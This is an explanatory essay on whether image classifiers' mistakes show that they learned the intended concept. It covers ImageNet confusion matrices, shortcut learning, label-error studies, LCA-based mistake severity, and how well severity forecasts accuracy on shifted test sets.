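# What the error patterns of image classifiers reveal about whether models learn the intended concept

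## From a plausible mistake to a learned concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "garter snake" or "teapot". Even good classifiers make mistakes, but the mistakes are not random. For example, a classifier is much more likely to mislabel a snake as another animal than as a teapot. Researchers study these error patterns to work out what a classifier has learned. Some take a wrong label with nearly the right meaning as a sign that the model has learned the category its designers intended. Others answer that animals look alike, appear against similar backgrounds and make up a large part of the usual list of labels, and that any of these facts could produce the same errors.

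### Scores, labels and the confusion matrix

The classifiers at issue are mostly neural networks. They pass a picture's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, and training on labelled examples fixes the numbers that the arithmetic uses. The last layer has one output for each label on the list and produces a raw score there. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

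q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the raw score for label i, q_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole list, so the probabilities add up to one. For example, if a photograph scores 5 for "snake", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "teapot" on a made-up list of three labels, the softmax gives 88%, 12% and 0.08%, and the program reports "snake". A standard classifier cannot answer "some reptile" or "none of these", so it has to return a label from the list even when the evidence in the picture is poor.

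In most of the experiments, that list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its categories come from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges noun meanings in a hierarchy in which a garter snake is a snake, a snake is a reptile, and a reptile is an animal. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. "ImageNet" usually refers to the smaller set made for a yearly competition, with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50 validation images per class. The organisers first drew the classes at random and then edited the list by hand. They allowed no class to sit above another in the hierarchy, and in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. As a result, there is no class "snake" or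 "dog". The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* has 17 kinds of snake and 118 breeds of dog, so "a snake called a dog" is shorthand for any of the 17 receiving any of the 118 labels.

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier predicts each class for images of each true class. Rows stand for true classes and columns for predicted ones, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and mistakes lie everywhere else. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents these tables for several convolutional networks, which are image models that apply small filters across the picture. When the rows and columns are ordered so that similar classes sit side by side, two large blocks appear, one for natural objects and one for artifacts, which together hold more than 98% of the errors. Guesses spread evenly over all the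 classes would land in the right block only about half the time. Smaller blocks also appear inside the large ones.

The pattern impresses people because nobody had given these networks the hierarchy and ordinary training penalises every wrong label equally, as Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) point out in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*. For example, a network is penalised no more for calling a snake a teapot than for calling it a dog. But when Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 competition, the major blocks in the matrix were already visible after a single pass through the training images. At that stage the network could tell broad groups apart but had barely begun to separate individual classes. So errors can stay within the right half of the hierarchy well before the network has much of a concept of any one class that could explain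 them.

### Two ways to be right

The intended concept is the category that the designers want the model to track, such as "snake", including in pictures unlike those in the training data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify those pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. A simple network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes' positions changed.

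Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so a high score on them cannot show which of the three rules a model has learned. This matters to designers because the rules give different answers when the model is used on new kinds of images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from each hospital's rate of pneumonia. This matters even more for a system that acts on its categories. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world, so a machine meant to make paperclips needs a representation that picks out paperclips.

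Learning a concept and relying on a shortcut are best thought of as two ends of a scale. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that concepts are learned in degrees, as when a child adds positive numbers correctly but fails on negative ones. A network could likewise identify snakes partly by their body shape and partly by the leaf litter around them.

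### The inference

Since accuracy leaves the matter open, mistakes look like a second source of evidence. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The model labelled a photograph of a snake "dog".
2. So the model finds snakes and dogs alike, in the sense that what it measures in the one also counts towards the other.
3. So the model uses features that belong to the concept, the ones that make a snake an animal.

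The move from 1 to 2 is fairly safe if there is no dog in the picture, but the move from 2 to 3 needs evidence. Photographs of snakes and dogs may both contain eyes and a head, but they may also share a brown patterned surface, a lawn, or a person's hand holding the animal. We cannot tell from the wrong label alone which of these shared features led to the error.

In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) explicitly link plausible mistakes to the features a network has learned. They hypothesise that features which carry over to new kinds of picture tend to be shared by classes that are close in the WordNet hierarchy, such as ostrich and crane, while misleading features turn up in distant classes, such as ostrich and lion. They measure closeness by LCA distance, which is how far up the hierarchy one must climb to reach a category that both labels share. A network that relies on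 a long neck and long legs should mistake an ostrich for a flamingo or a crane, while one that relies on grass might answer "lion" or "jaguar". The hypothesis is sensible, but lions and jaguars are animals too, so checking only whether the wrong label is an animal would not reveal that the network relies on grass.

The broader idea that wrong answers carry information goes back at least to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They looked at the probabilities a network gives to wrong labels even when its answer is right. The probability of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck is very small, but still many times larger than that of mistaking it for a carrot. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) credits them with naming this hidden information "dark knowledge". To bring it out, they divided every raw score by a number T, the temperature,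 before applying the softmax. In the three-label example above, T = 4 turns 88%, 12% and 0.08% into roughly 56%, 34% and 10%. They then trained a smaller network to reproduce the softened probabilities, a procedure they named distillation.

A large network trained on handwritten digits made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the usual way, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network this way, so its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. After they adjusted its bias against answering "3", the small network correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

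The wrong labels therefore contain a good deal of information about how the big network generalises. That may not be how its designers wanted it to generalise, and distillation would presumably pass on a grass detector as readily as a neck detector. With digits, the information is about appearance, namely which 2s look like a 3 and which look like a 7.

### What one mistake is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the inference. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

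One alternative to a learned concept is random guessing. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, count 398 animal classes among ImageNet's 1,000: 269 wild animals, 127 domestic breeds, and two extinct creatures, the trilobite and the triceratops. This matches the published class list, where animals fill the first 398 places. A photograph from one of the snake classes therefore has 999 possible wrong labels, of which 397 are animals, so a random wrong guess is an animal about 40% of the time. Even if a model with the right concept always errs within animals, each such mistake favors that hypothesis over random guessing by 1/0.397, or about 2.5 to 1, which is the most any hypothesis can achieve against random guessing on this evidence.

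Ten independent mistakes of this kind would together provide evidence of about 10,000 to 1 against random guessing. But nobody held that hypothesis, since a trained network plainly does not guess at random.

The ratio of 2.5 also depends partly on which labels are on the list. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) objects that dog breeds make up more than 10% of the dataset, and because of them a random wrong guess for a snake is a dog about 12% of the time. If the list contained only animals, every mistake would be an animal and the ratio would drop to 1. A narrower mistake can be stronger evidence. Only 16 of the 999 wrong labels are other snakes, so confusing one snake with another could favour a hypothesis over random guessing by as much as 62 to 1.

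A model may also confuse animals mostly with other animals because it relies on a shortcut, and this is the serious alternative to its having learned the concept. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 95% of mistakes stay within animals for a model with the right concept, and 90% for a model that relies on grass and foliage, because so much of what people photograph on grass is animals. Each mistake within animals then favours the concept by only 1.06 to 1. Ten of them would favour it by about 1.7 to 1 if they were independent, but ten errors caused by the same lawn are hardly independent. A mistake outside the animals is twice as probable under the shortcut, so it is much stronger evidence than a mistake within them.

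Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built such a rival. They picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled an animal "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It therefore mistook huskies in snow for wolves. That mistake is plausible, but with only two labels it was the only one possible for a husky, so its plausibility was no evidence of what the classifier had learned. The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing which parts of the pictures had driven its predictions.

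### Three readings of a plausible mistake

One view, the concept reading, is that plausible mistakes show that a model has learned the intended concept, or a good part of it. Shi and colleagues defend a version based on consistency over many images. They argue that if a model's wrong labels are consistently close to the correct ones in WordNet, the model has probably learned features that will also work on unfamiliar images. Ordinary training doesn't favour near misses over wild ones, so a grasp of the category is a natural explanation for the near misses.

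The look-alike reading offers a different cause for the same pattern. Things with related meanings tend to look alike and turn up in the same places, so a network that registers only texture, pose and scenery would also make mostly plausible mistakes. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compare classes through the final-layer weights attached to each label. They name shared environments and purely visual detail as possible reasons why a network places two classes closer together than WordNet does. Alsallakh and colleagues likewise found that background features helped to distinguish whole groups of classes, including fishes.

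The shared-mistakes reading takes people as the standard because the intended concept is a human one. On this view, a mistake suggests that a model has learned the concept only if people make it too, and the closeness of two labels in a dictionary matters little. Olmo and colleagues come near this position by defining a reasonable mistake as one people expect. They had 46 online workers rate, from 0 to 4, how understandable each confusion among ten classes would be. But people may expect mistakes they would not make themselves, so a stricter test measures error consistency, the agreement beyond chance between a person and a network on which images they get right or wrong.

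## Checking by hand which ImageNet mistakes are mistakes

All three readings assume that the model was wrong. ImageNet attaches one label to each photograph, and the usual score counts any other answer as an error. If a photograph labelled "tape player" also shows a cassette, a classifier that answers "cassette" is marked wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) therefore checked whether each remaining mistake of two strong classifiers was really a mistake. The title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that a model had called a "bagel".

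### Five reviewers and 676 apparent mistakes

The first classifier, ViT-3B, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across all of them. It has about three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its developers trained it on a much larger image collection before tuning it to ImageNet. The second, Greedy Soups, averages the parameters of several separately tuned networks. ViT-3B scores 89.5% against the original labels, and Greedy Soups scores 90.9%.

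The reviewers started from a set of labels that Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues created in 2020. Shankar's team collected the answers of some 70 models on 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images and had experts decide which answers were acceptable. About a fifth of the images had more than one valid label. Under this multi-label scoring, an answer is correct if it matches any valid label for the image. ViT-3B scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes.

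For 221 of the 676 apparent mistakes, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had checked it. All five reviewers judged each of these and discussed any case where they disagreed. They decided what a class covers by looking at its other validation photographs rather than the dictionary definition. Some cases needed further research. For example, ViT-3B had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city, found pictures of its taxis with the same car model and number plates, and accepted the answer.

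After a second review of the remaining cases, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) had been ruled out because the model's answer was correct, the picture was unclear, or the original label was wrong. For example, the model answered "fly" for a photograph labelled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, which is a fly. The proportion was similar elsewhere. Of 198 new answers from Greedy Soups, 92 were correct or had a faulty label. The same was true of 47 of 100 sampled errors on ImageNetV2, a later test set that other researchers collected in the same way.

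That left 378 real mistakes for ViT-3B and 249 for Greedy Soups. The reviewers called a mistake major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as labelling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Labelling a kuvasz "Great Pyrenees", another large white dog, was minor. About 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 36% of Greedy Soups' were major. Yet both models beat the best human on the 1,000 images that human experts had also labelled, scoring 97.8% and 98.6% against 97.4%. A network can therefore make fewer mistakes than a trained person and still make some that hardly any person would.

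### What kind of mistake

The reviewers also sorted the mistakes by apparent cause:

| Category | Example | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: two similar classes | a wall clock called "sundial" | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary: the object has no class of its own, and the answer is a similar class | a chinchilla called "hamster" in a photograph labelled "syringe" | 14.3% | 10.4% |
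| Spurious correlation: the surroundings fit the answer, but the object is absent or quite different | a desk with a monitor and mouse called "desktop computer" | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual specimen that resembles another class | a stove called "hamper" | 7.9% | 7.6% |

These categories don't fit well with the idea that a plausible mistake is a wrong label close in meaning to the right one. The network labeled a "syringe" image "hamster" because it had detected the chinchilla in the picture and "hamster" was the nearest label on the list, even though "hamster" and "syringe" seem unrelated. "Desktop computer" seems a sensible label for a photograph of a monitor and mouse, but the reviewers attributed that mistake to context because the photograph contains no such computer.

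When ViT-3B called a hammer a "shovel", it seems to have been responding to the hammer's pose and setting rather than to any grasp of what a tool is. The labels alone would make the error look like a near miss, since both are hand tools. *When does dough become a bagel?* gives the ten training pictures that are closest to this one by the network's internal measurements. All ten show shovels standing upright outdoors, as the hammer does, and no other hammer in the validation set is either upright or outdoors. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody tested whether the answer would change if the hammer were moved indoors. For a picture mistakenly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten closest training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, so the model seems to have learned from the training pictures themselves to associate cluttered dishes with that label.

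### How many of them are informative

Most of the 676 apparent mistakes are very weak evidence of whether the network learned the intended concept, because their likelihood ratio is close to 1. When the network names a second object in the picture, its answer is correct but doesn't show how it would have classified the first. A network with a sound concept of each breed is about as likely to confuse a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees as one that relies on white fur and a lawn.

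The mistakes most likely to be informative are those that the image itself does little to explain. Across 20,000 images, the reviewers attributed 52 of ViT-3B's mistakes to spurious correlation, and these are evidence that the model has not learned the intended concept. Their rarity is only weak evidence that it has, because a shortcut usually still works on test images from the same source.

Later relabelling makes the informative group look even smaller. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images show more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show none. One photograph was originally labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the team traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the animal a sidewinder,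 a species that evolved separately to look almost the same. Under the original label, a classifier that correctly answered "sidewinder" would have been marked wrong, and its answer would have looked like a plausible confusion between two similar snakes.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to examine the 1,892 validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, where any blind spot the networks share should show up. Among the images with a settled annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, or about 200 images, showed a single, correctly labelled object.

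Wrong labels can also cause wrong answers to be scored as correct. For an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's scores against the old and new labels. These figures imply that EVA-02, the most accurate ImageNet-trained classifier tested, still gave the original label on about 60% of the images where the annotators had rejected it. For GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the share was about 38%. The original label usually reflects the search term that turned up the picture. A network trained on a million such labels can learn what kinds of pictures each search term turns up, and so be marked correct for naming something that is not in the image. The 60% figure is rough because the annotators were fallible too. When they rechecked disputed images, they adopted GPT-4o's answer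 or added it to their own in about half the cases.

### Fifty opinions on each image

A panel of five people can decide what a picture shows, but it is too small to measure how likely people are to mistake the picture for a particular other thing. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in six animal and four vehicle classes. They paid 2,571 online workers to sort 200 images each and obtained 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. The photographs are only 32 pixels on a side, which helped, because people hardly ever disagree about sharp pictures of such different things. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the spread of answers for every image.

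This helps separate mistakes caused by the image from mistakes caused by the network. If a third of the workers call a certain blurred cat a dog, we learn little about a network that does the same. If none of 51 workers says "dog", probably fewer than 6% of people would, and the cause more likely lies in the network. A confusion matrix hides this difference because it counts both mistakes in the same cell.

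Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary networks often agreed with people on the most likely label but spread the remaining probability differently. When they trained networks on the full spread of human answers instead of single labels, the networks' second choices improved by about 5% on average. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar test set, where, for instance, zebras counted as horses. This modestly supports the shared-mistakes reading, because it shows that what people confuse contains information that helps a network with unfamiliar pictures. But a network that happens to make human-like mistakes hasn't necessarily acquired the same information by itself.

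CIFAR-10H also has a narrow range, with none of the fine distinctions that cause most errors on ImageNet. According to *Scaling and Disagreements*, its workers mostly disagreed when a picture was too poor to show which animal it was, so the spread of their labels reflects image quality more than the boundaries between concepts. Five of the nine wrong labels for any animal are other animals, so a random wrong guess about an animal looks plausible more than half the time.

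Without such human data, researchers have to decide by rule which mistakes are human-like, and their rules conflict. Peterson and colleagues mention confusing a dog with a cat as an error that might count in a network's favor, compared with confusing it with a truck. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) presents a system that sorts errors automatically, and for animals it defines every confusion between species as non-human, such as calling a cat a dog. That definition is easy to compute, but it assumes in advance which mistakes are human-like, which CIFAR-10H was built to measure.

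### Automatic reviews and newer models

Expert review is too slow to repeat for hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that imitates it and ran it on 962 models. The program first accepts answers that fit an overlapping class or a second labelled object. It then tries four explanations, from the mildest to the most serious:

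1. The answer and a correct label belong to the same group of easily confused classes. The team drew up 161 such groups by hand.
2. The answer resembles something in the picture that has no class of its own.
3. The picture is one that Vasudevan's panel had marked as unusual for its class.
4. The answer is a class that often appears in pictures together with a correct one, as skis do with ski masks.

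The program labels any remaining mistake an unexplained failure. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, and its classifications matched the human panel's on 73.1% of the rest. Most of these matches were fine-grained mistakes. The program identified only 7 of the 52 mistakes that the panel had attributed to spurious correlation. Its fourth test uses only information about pairs of ImageNet classes, so it can't detect a lawn or a hammer's upright pose. The automatic review is therefore weakest on the mistakes that matter most for judging what a network has learned.

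With that caution, the program's results suggest that the mix of errors changes as models improve. The share of unexplained failures falls as accuracy rises, and at equal accuracy it tends to fall faster for models trained on more images. For living things, fine-grained confusions become the main type of error, accounting for up to 88% of the errors that remain after multi-label scoring. For artifacts, the share attributed to spurious correlations grows instead, to as much as 15% in the best models. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no significant difference between their two models in the category or severity of mistakes, but a comparison of 378 mistakes with 249 could easily miss a moderate shift.

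They also assembled 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. Most older networks, from AlexNet onwards, got between 10 and 25 of these right. CoCa, an image-text model tuned to ImageNet and one of the strongest of its day, got 42. So even obvious mistakes can disappear as models improve. The comparison slightly favours new models, though, because the images were chosen from those that other models got wrong.

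New labels exist for evaluating the models of 2026, but there is no comparable breakdown of their errors by cause. Volkov and colleagues found that the corrected labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02 gained only 0.05 points. A good part of the general-purpose model's apparent weakness therefore came from errors in the original labels. Because such models reply in words, they can also give an answer that is not one of the classes, which a standard classifier cannot do. When Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 1,000 class names and told it to choose one, it answered with something else in 5.3% of cases. The figure rose to 16.4% for photographs that contained nothing on the list.

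## Scoring wrong labels on a tree of meanings

Reviewers can judge a few hundred mistakes by hand, but comparing dozens of models on 50,000 images requires a score that a program can compute for each wrong label. The usual choice is lowest common ancestor (LCA) distance, which measures how far up the WordNet hierarchy the nearest category containing both the wrong label and the correct one is. Mistake severity is the average LCA distance over a model's wrong answers only.

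### How far a dog is from a snake

For a true class y and a predicted class ŷ, the distance is

D(ŷ, y) = f(y) − f(a)

Here a is the lowest category that contains both classes, and f measures how specific a category is. The simplest choice for f is depth, the number of steps from the top of the tree. But WordNet's editors divided some subjects much more finely than others, so a single step can represent a larger difference in meaning in some branches than in others. *BREEDS* (2020) notes that the branch for "dog" is 25 times the size of the branch for "cat".

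Shi and colleagues avoid counting steps. They set f(c) = −log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the share of the classes that fall under category c. One class in 1,000 scores about 10 bits, and a category that contains everything scores 0. After the subtraction, the distance is simply log₂ of the number of classes under the shared category, so each extra bit means that the shared category is twice as large. The class counts in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* give these distances for a photograph of a garter snake:

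| Wrong answer | Lowest shared category | Classes in it | Distance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another snake | snake, or a smaller group | at most 17 | at most 4.1 |
| A dog | vertebrate | 337 | 8.4 |
| A beetle | animal | 398 | 8.6 |
| A teapot | nearly everything | 932 to 1,000 | 9.9 to 10.0 |

By this measure, the distance from a snake to a dog is most of the distance from a snake to a teapot. An ostrich and a goldfish are exactly as far from a snake as a dog is, and a beetle is only a quarter of a bit farther. The distances also depend on the list of labels. If ImageNet had one class for all dogs instead of 118, there would be 220 vertebrate classes and the distance from a snake to a dog would be 7.8 bits.

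Distances on the tree don't depend on colour or shape. Peychev and colleagues, in grouping easily confused classes, put the green mamba, vine snake and green snake with the American chameleon and green lizard. They put the other 14 snakes, including the sidewinder, in a separate group with the alligator lizard. On the tree, though, a green mamba is closer to a sidewinder (at most 4.1 bits) than to a green lizard (about 5 bits).

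Mistake severity averages these distances over the m images that a model gets wrong:

S = (1/m) Σ D(ŷ_i, y_i)

If a model made only three mistakes, calling one snake another kind of snake, a second snake a dog and a third a teapot, its severity would be about 7.5 bits. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies this measure to models that take a picture as input and answer in words, but counts taxonomic ranks instead of bits. For a picture of a frog, naming the wrong frog family scores 1 and naming a mouse scores 3. Because the models can answer with any name, a program must first find each name's place on the tree. For example, "Hyla cinerea" gets full credit for *Dryophytes cinereus* because both names refer to the same tree frog.

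### Fewer mistakes, about as severe

In its early years, the ImageNet competition reported a hierarchical error alongside the ordinary error rate. The organisers dropped it after finding that both measures ranked the entrants in the same order. Their version averaged the distance between the predicted and true labels over all test images, counting each correct answer as 0, so it equalled the error rate multiplied by the severity, which is the average distance for wrong answers. If severity hardly differs between models, the hierarchical error adds little information to the error rate.

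In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) measured the severity of mistakes separately from their frequency for a series of well-known networks. They defined severity as the height of the lowest category containing both the true and predicted classes, meaning the number of steps from that category down to its furthest class. ImageNet error had fallen sharply over the years, but the spread of severities among the remaining mistakes had changed very little. The make-up of the dataset alone does not explain this pattern, because randomly paired images gave a substantially different spread.

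This is a problem for the concept reading, the view that plausible mistakes show that a model has learned the intended concept. If networks had become more accurate by learning better concepts, and better concepts lead to wrong labels that are closer in meaning to the correct ones, then the severity of mistakes should have fallen along with the error rate.

A defender could reply that the mix of mistakes changed. Many apparent mistakes of strong classifiers come from faulty labels or from pictures with several objects, and in these cases the answer can be very far from the label on the tree. The answer "hamster" for a chinchilla in a photograph labelled "syringe" scores as an error of about 10 bits. As networks make fewer real mistakes, such cases make up a larger share of the rest and could keep the average severity high even as the real mistakes become milder. Bertinetto and colleagues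 used the original labels, so their averages cannot rule this out. But if the reply is right, severity on the original labels is poor evidence either for or against a model having learned the intended concepts, at least for accurate models.

### Lowering the average by making more mistakes

Bertinetto and colleagues also tried to train networks to make milder mistakes. Ordinary training asks a network to give the true class a probability of 100% and every other class 0%. Their soft labels give some of the probability to related classes:

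target for class A when the truth is C = exp(−β d(A, C)) / Σ_B exp(−β d(B, C))

Here d is the height of the shared category divided by the height of the whole tree, and β controls how sharply the target falls off with distance. On a tree 13 levels high, a class with the same immediate parent as the true class can receive about a tenth of the true class's share when β is 30, and about two thirds when β is 5. With a very large β, the method reduces to ordinary training.

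They tested this on a 608-class subset of ImageNet with a tree of that height. Soft labels with β = 5 lowered severity from 6.97 to 6.62 but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.3%. The increase in errors outweighed the drop in severity, so the average distance from the correct label over all images rose from 2.20 to 2.47.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, traced this to the division by the number of mistakes. Suppose a model makes m mistakes with a total distance of d_h, and a second model makes exactly the same mistakes plus n milder ones with a total distance of d_l. If d_l/n is smaller than d_h/m, then

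(d_h + d_l) / (m + n) < d_h / m

so the second model scores better although it has improved on nothing. The figures from Bertinetto and colleagues fit this pattern. Adding 5.7 new mistakes per hundred images, with an average height of 4.7, to the ordinary network's existing mistakes would produce the whole drop in severity. When Karthik and colleagues retrained such networks and counted mistakes at each height, they found roughly that: about as many severe mistakes as before, and more mild ones. Averaged over all images, ordinary training gave close to the best result of any method they tried.

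In the extreme case, which Shi and colleagues mention, a model that always chose the nearest wrong class would get an excellent severity score despite never being right.

Mistakes can also become less severe without any change in what a network has learned. Karthik and colleagues left ordinary networks as they were, including their features (the patterns they detect in a picture), and changed only the rule for choosing an answer. Their rule picks the label with the smallest expected distance from the truth instead of the most probable label. Suppose a network gives "teapot" 40% and two kinds of snake 30% each. It would normally answer "teapot", which has an expected distance of about 6.0 bits, using the distances above. Either snake has an expected distance of at most 5.2 bits, so the new rule picks a snake. The rule never overturns an answer with a probability above one half, so it changed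 the networks' first answers only slightly. But it brought their second, third and later guesses much closer to the truth on the tree.

### Forecasting accuracy on unfamiliar pictures

In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi and colleagues argue that the severity of a model's mistakes on ordinary photographs can predict how well it will do on different kinds of pictures, such as sketches. This is the strongest case for using mistakes to infer which concepts a model has learned, because testing could prove the prediction wrong.

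In their ostrich example, a network that relies on the long neck tends to mistake ostriches for cranes, and one that relies on grass tends to mistake them for lions. A drawing on white paper still shows the neck but not the grass. The researchers cannot list the features a network uses, so they use the class hierarchy instead, because it stays the same when photographs become drawings (an ostrich is a bird in both). If the features that carry over to drawings follow the hierarchy, networks that make less severe errors on ImageNet should be more accurate on the drawings.

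They illustrate this with a simulation. Four classes form two pairs of siblings, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. One feature has average values of 1, 3, 15 and 17 for the four classes, so siblings are close together. A rival feature has average values of 1, 17, 7 and 21, which puts class 1 nearest to class 3 and class 2 nearest to class 4. A simple classifier that used the rival feature was wrong 14% of the time on ordinary test data, and its mistakes had an average distance of 2.0. The classifier that used the sibling feature was wrong more often, 33% of the time, but with an average distance of 1.0. When the rival feature was missing from the shifted test data, the classifier that relied on it was wrong 75% of the time, the same as random guessing among four classes, while the sibling-feature classifier was wrong 32% of the time.

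The simulation shows that the reasoning is coherent, but the researchers decided in advance that the feature that followed the tree would survive. If they had removed that feature instead, the classifier with the milder mistakes would have fallen to chance. It therefore matters whether misleading cues in photographs usually cut across the tree. Some do not. For example, many fish share water as a cue, and Alsallakh and colleagues found that background features helped networks to recognise fishes as a group.

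For the real test, Shi and colleagues collected 75 trained models. Thirty-six were vision models trained on ImageNet's labels, from AlexNet to recent transformers. The other 39 were image-text models, mostly versions of CLIP, which learned from images with captions. The team measured every model's accuracy and severity on ImageNet and its accuracy on five shifted test sets:

- ImageNet-v2, a fresh collection of photographs gathered in the same way as the original
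- ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings
- ImageNet-R, with paintings, toys and other renditions
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified them
- ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual positions and settings

The table gives R², the share of the variation between models on each shifted set that a straight-line forecast explains. An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every model. "LCA" means severity on ImageNet, in bits, and "accuracy" means accuracy on ImageNet.

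| Shifted test set | All 75: accuracy | All 75: LCA | Vision: accuracy | Vision: LCA | Image-text: accuracy | Image-text: LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.962 | 0.339 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.691 |
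| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.936 |

Across all 75 models, the severity of a model's mistakes predicts its accuracy far better than ImageNet accuracy does on every test set except ImageNet-v2. Severity accounts for 92% of the differences in accuracy between models on ObjectNet and 70% on ImageNet-A, while ImageNet accuracy accounts for 27% and about 1%, respectively.

For example, ResNet-50 classifies 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly, while a CLIP model with a similar image network manages only 57.9%. Yet the CLIP model is more accurate on ImageNet-R (56.2% to 36.1%) and ObjectNet (39.8% to 31.6%). It also leads on ImageNet-A (21.8% to 1.8%), but partly because that set consists of pictures ResNet-50 had failed on. The CLIP model's mistakes on ImageNet are slightly milder, at 6.33 bits against 6.54 for ResNet-50, so the severity of mistakes on ImageNet correctly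 predicts which network does better on the other sets, while accuracy on ImageNet does not.

Severity also compared well with methods that need pictures from the new test set, such as forecasting a model's accuracy from its average confidence on those pictures. Severity gave the smallest forecasting error on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and practically tied with average confidence on ImageNet-R.

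Shi and colleagues explain the exception by how much ImageNet-v2 resembles ImageNet. Cues that mislead models on other test sets still work on this one, so a model can rely on them without doing worse. This explanation fits their argument, but any measure on which image-text models score better would also do badly on a test set where networks trained on ImageNet keep their advantage.

### One line or two

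The right-hand columns of the table weaken the result considerably. When vision models and image-text models are considered separately, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted sets about as well as severity does. ImageNet accuracy is the better predictor in six of these ten comparisons and severity in four, mostly by about 0.01 to 0.03. Severity has a clear lead only for image-text models on ImageNet-A, 0.691 to 0.578.

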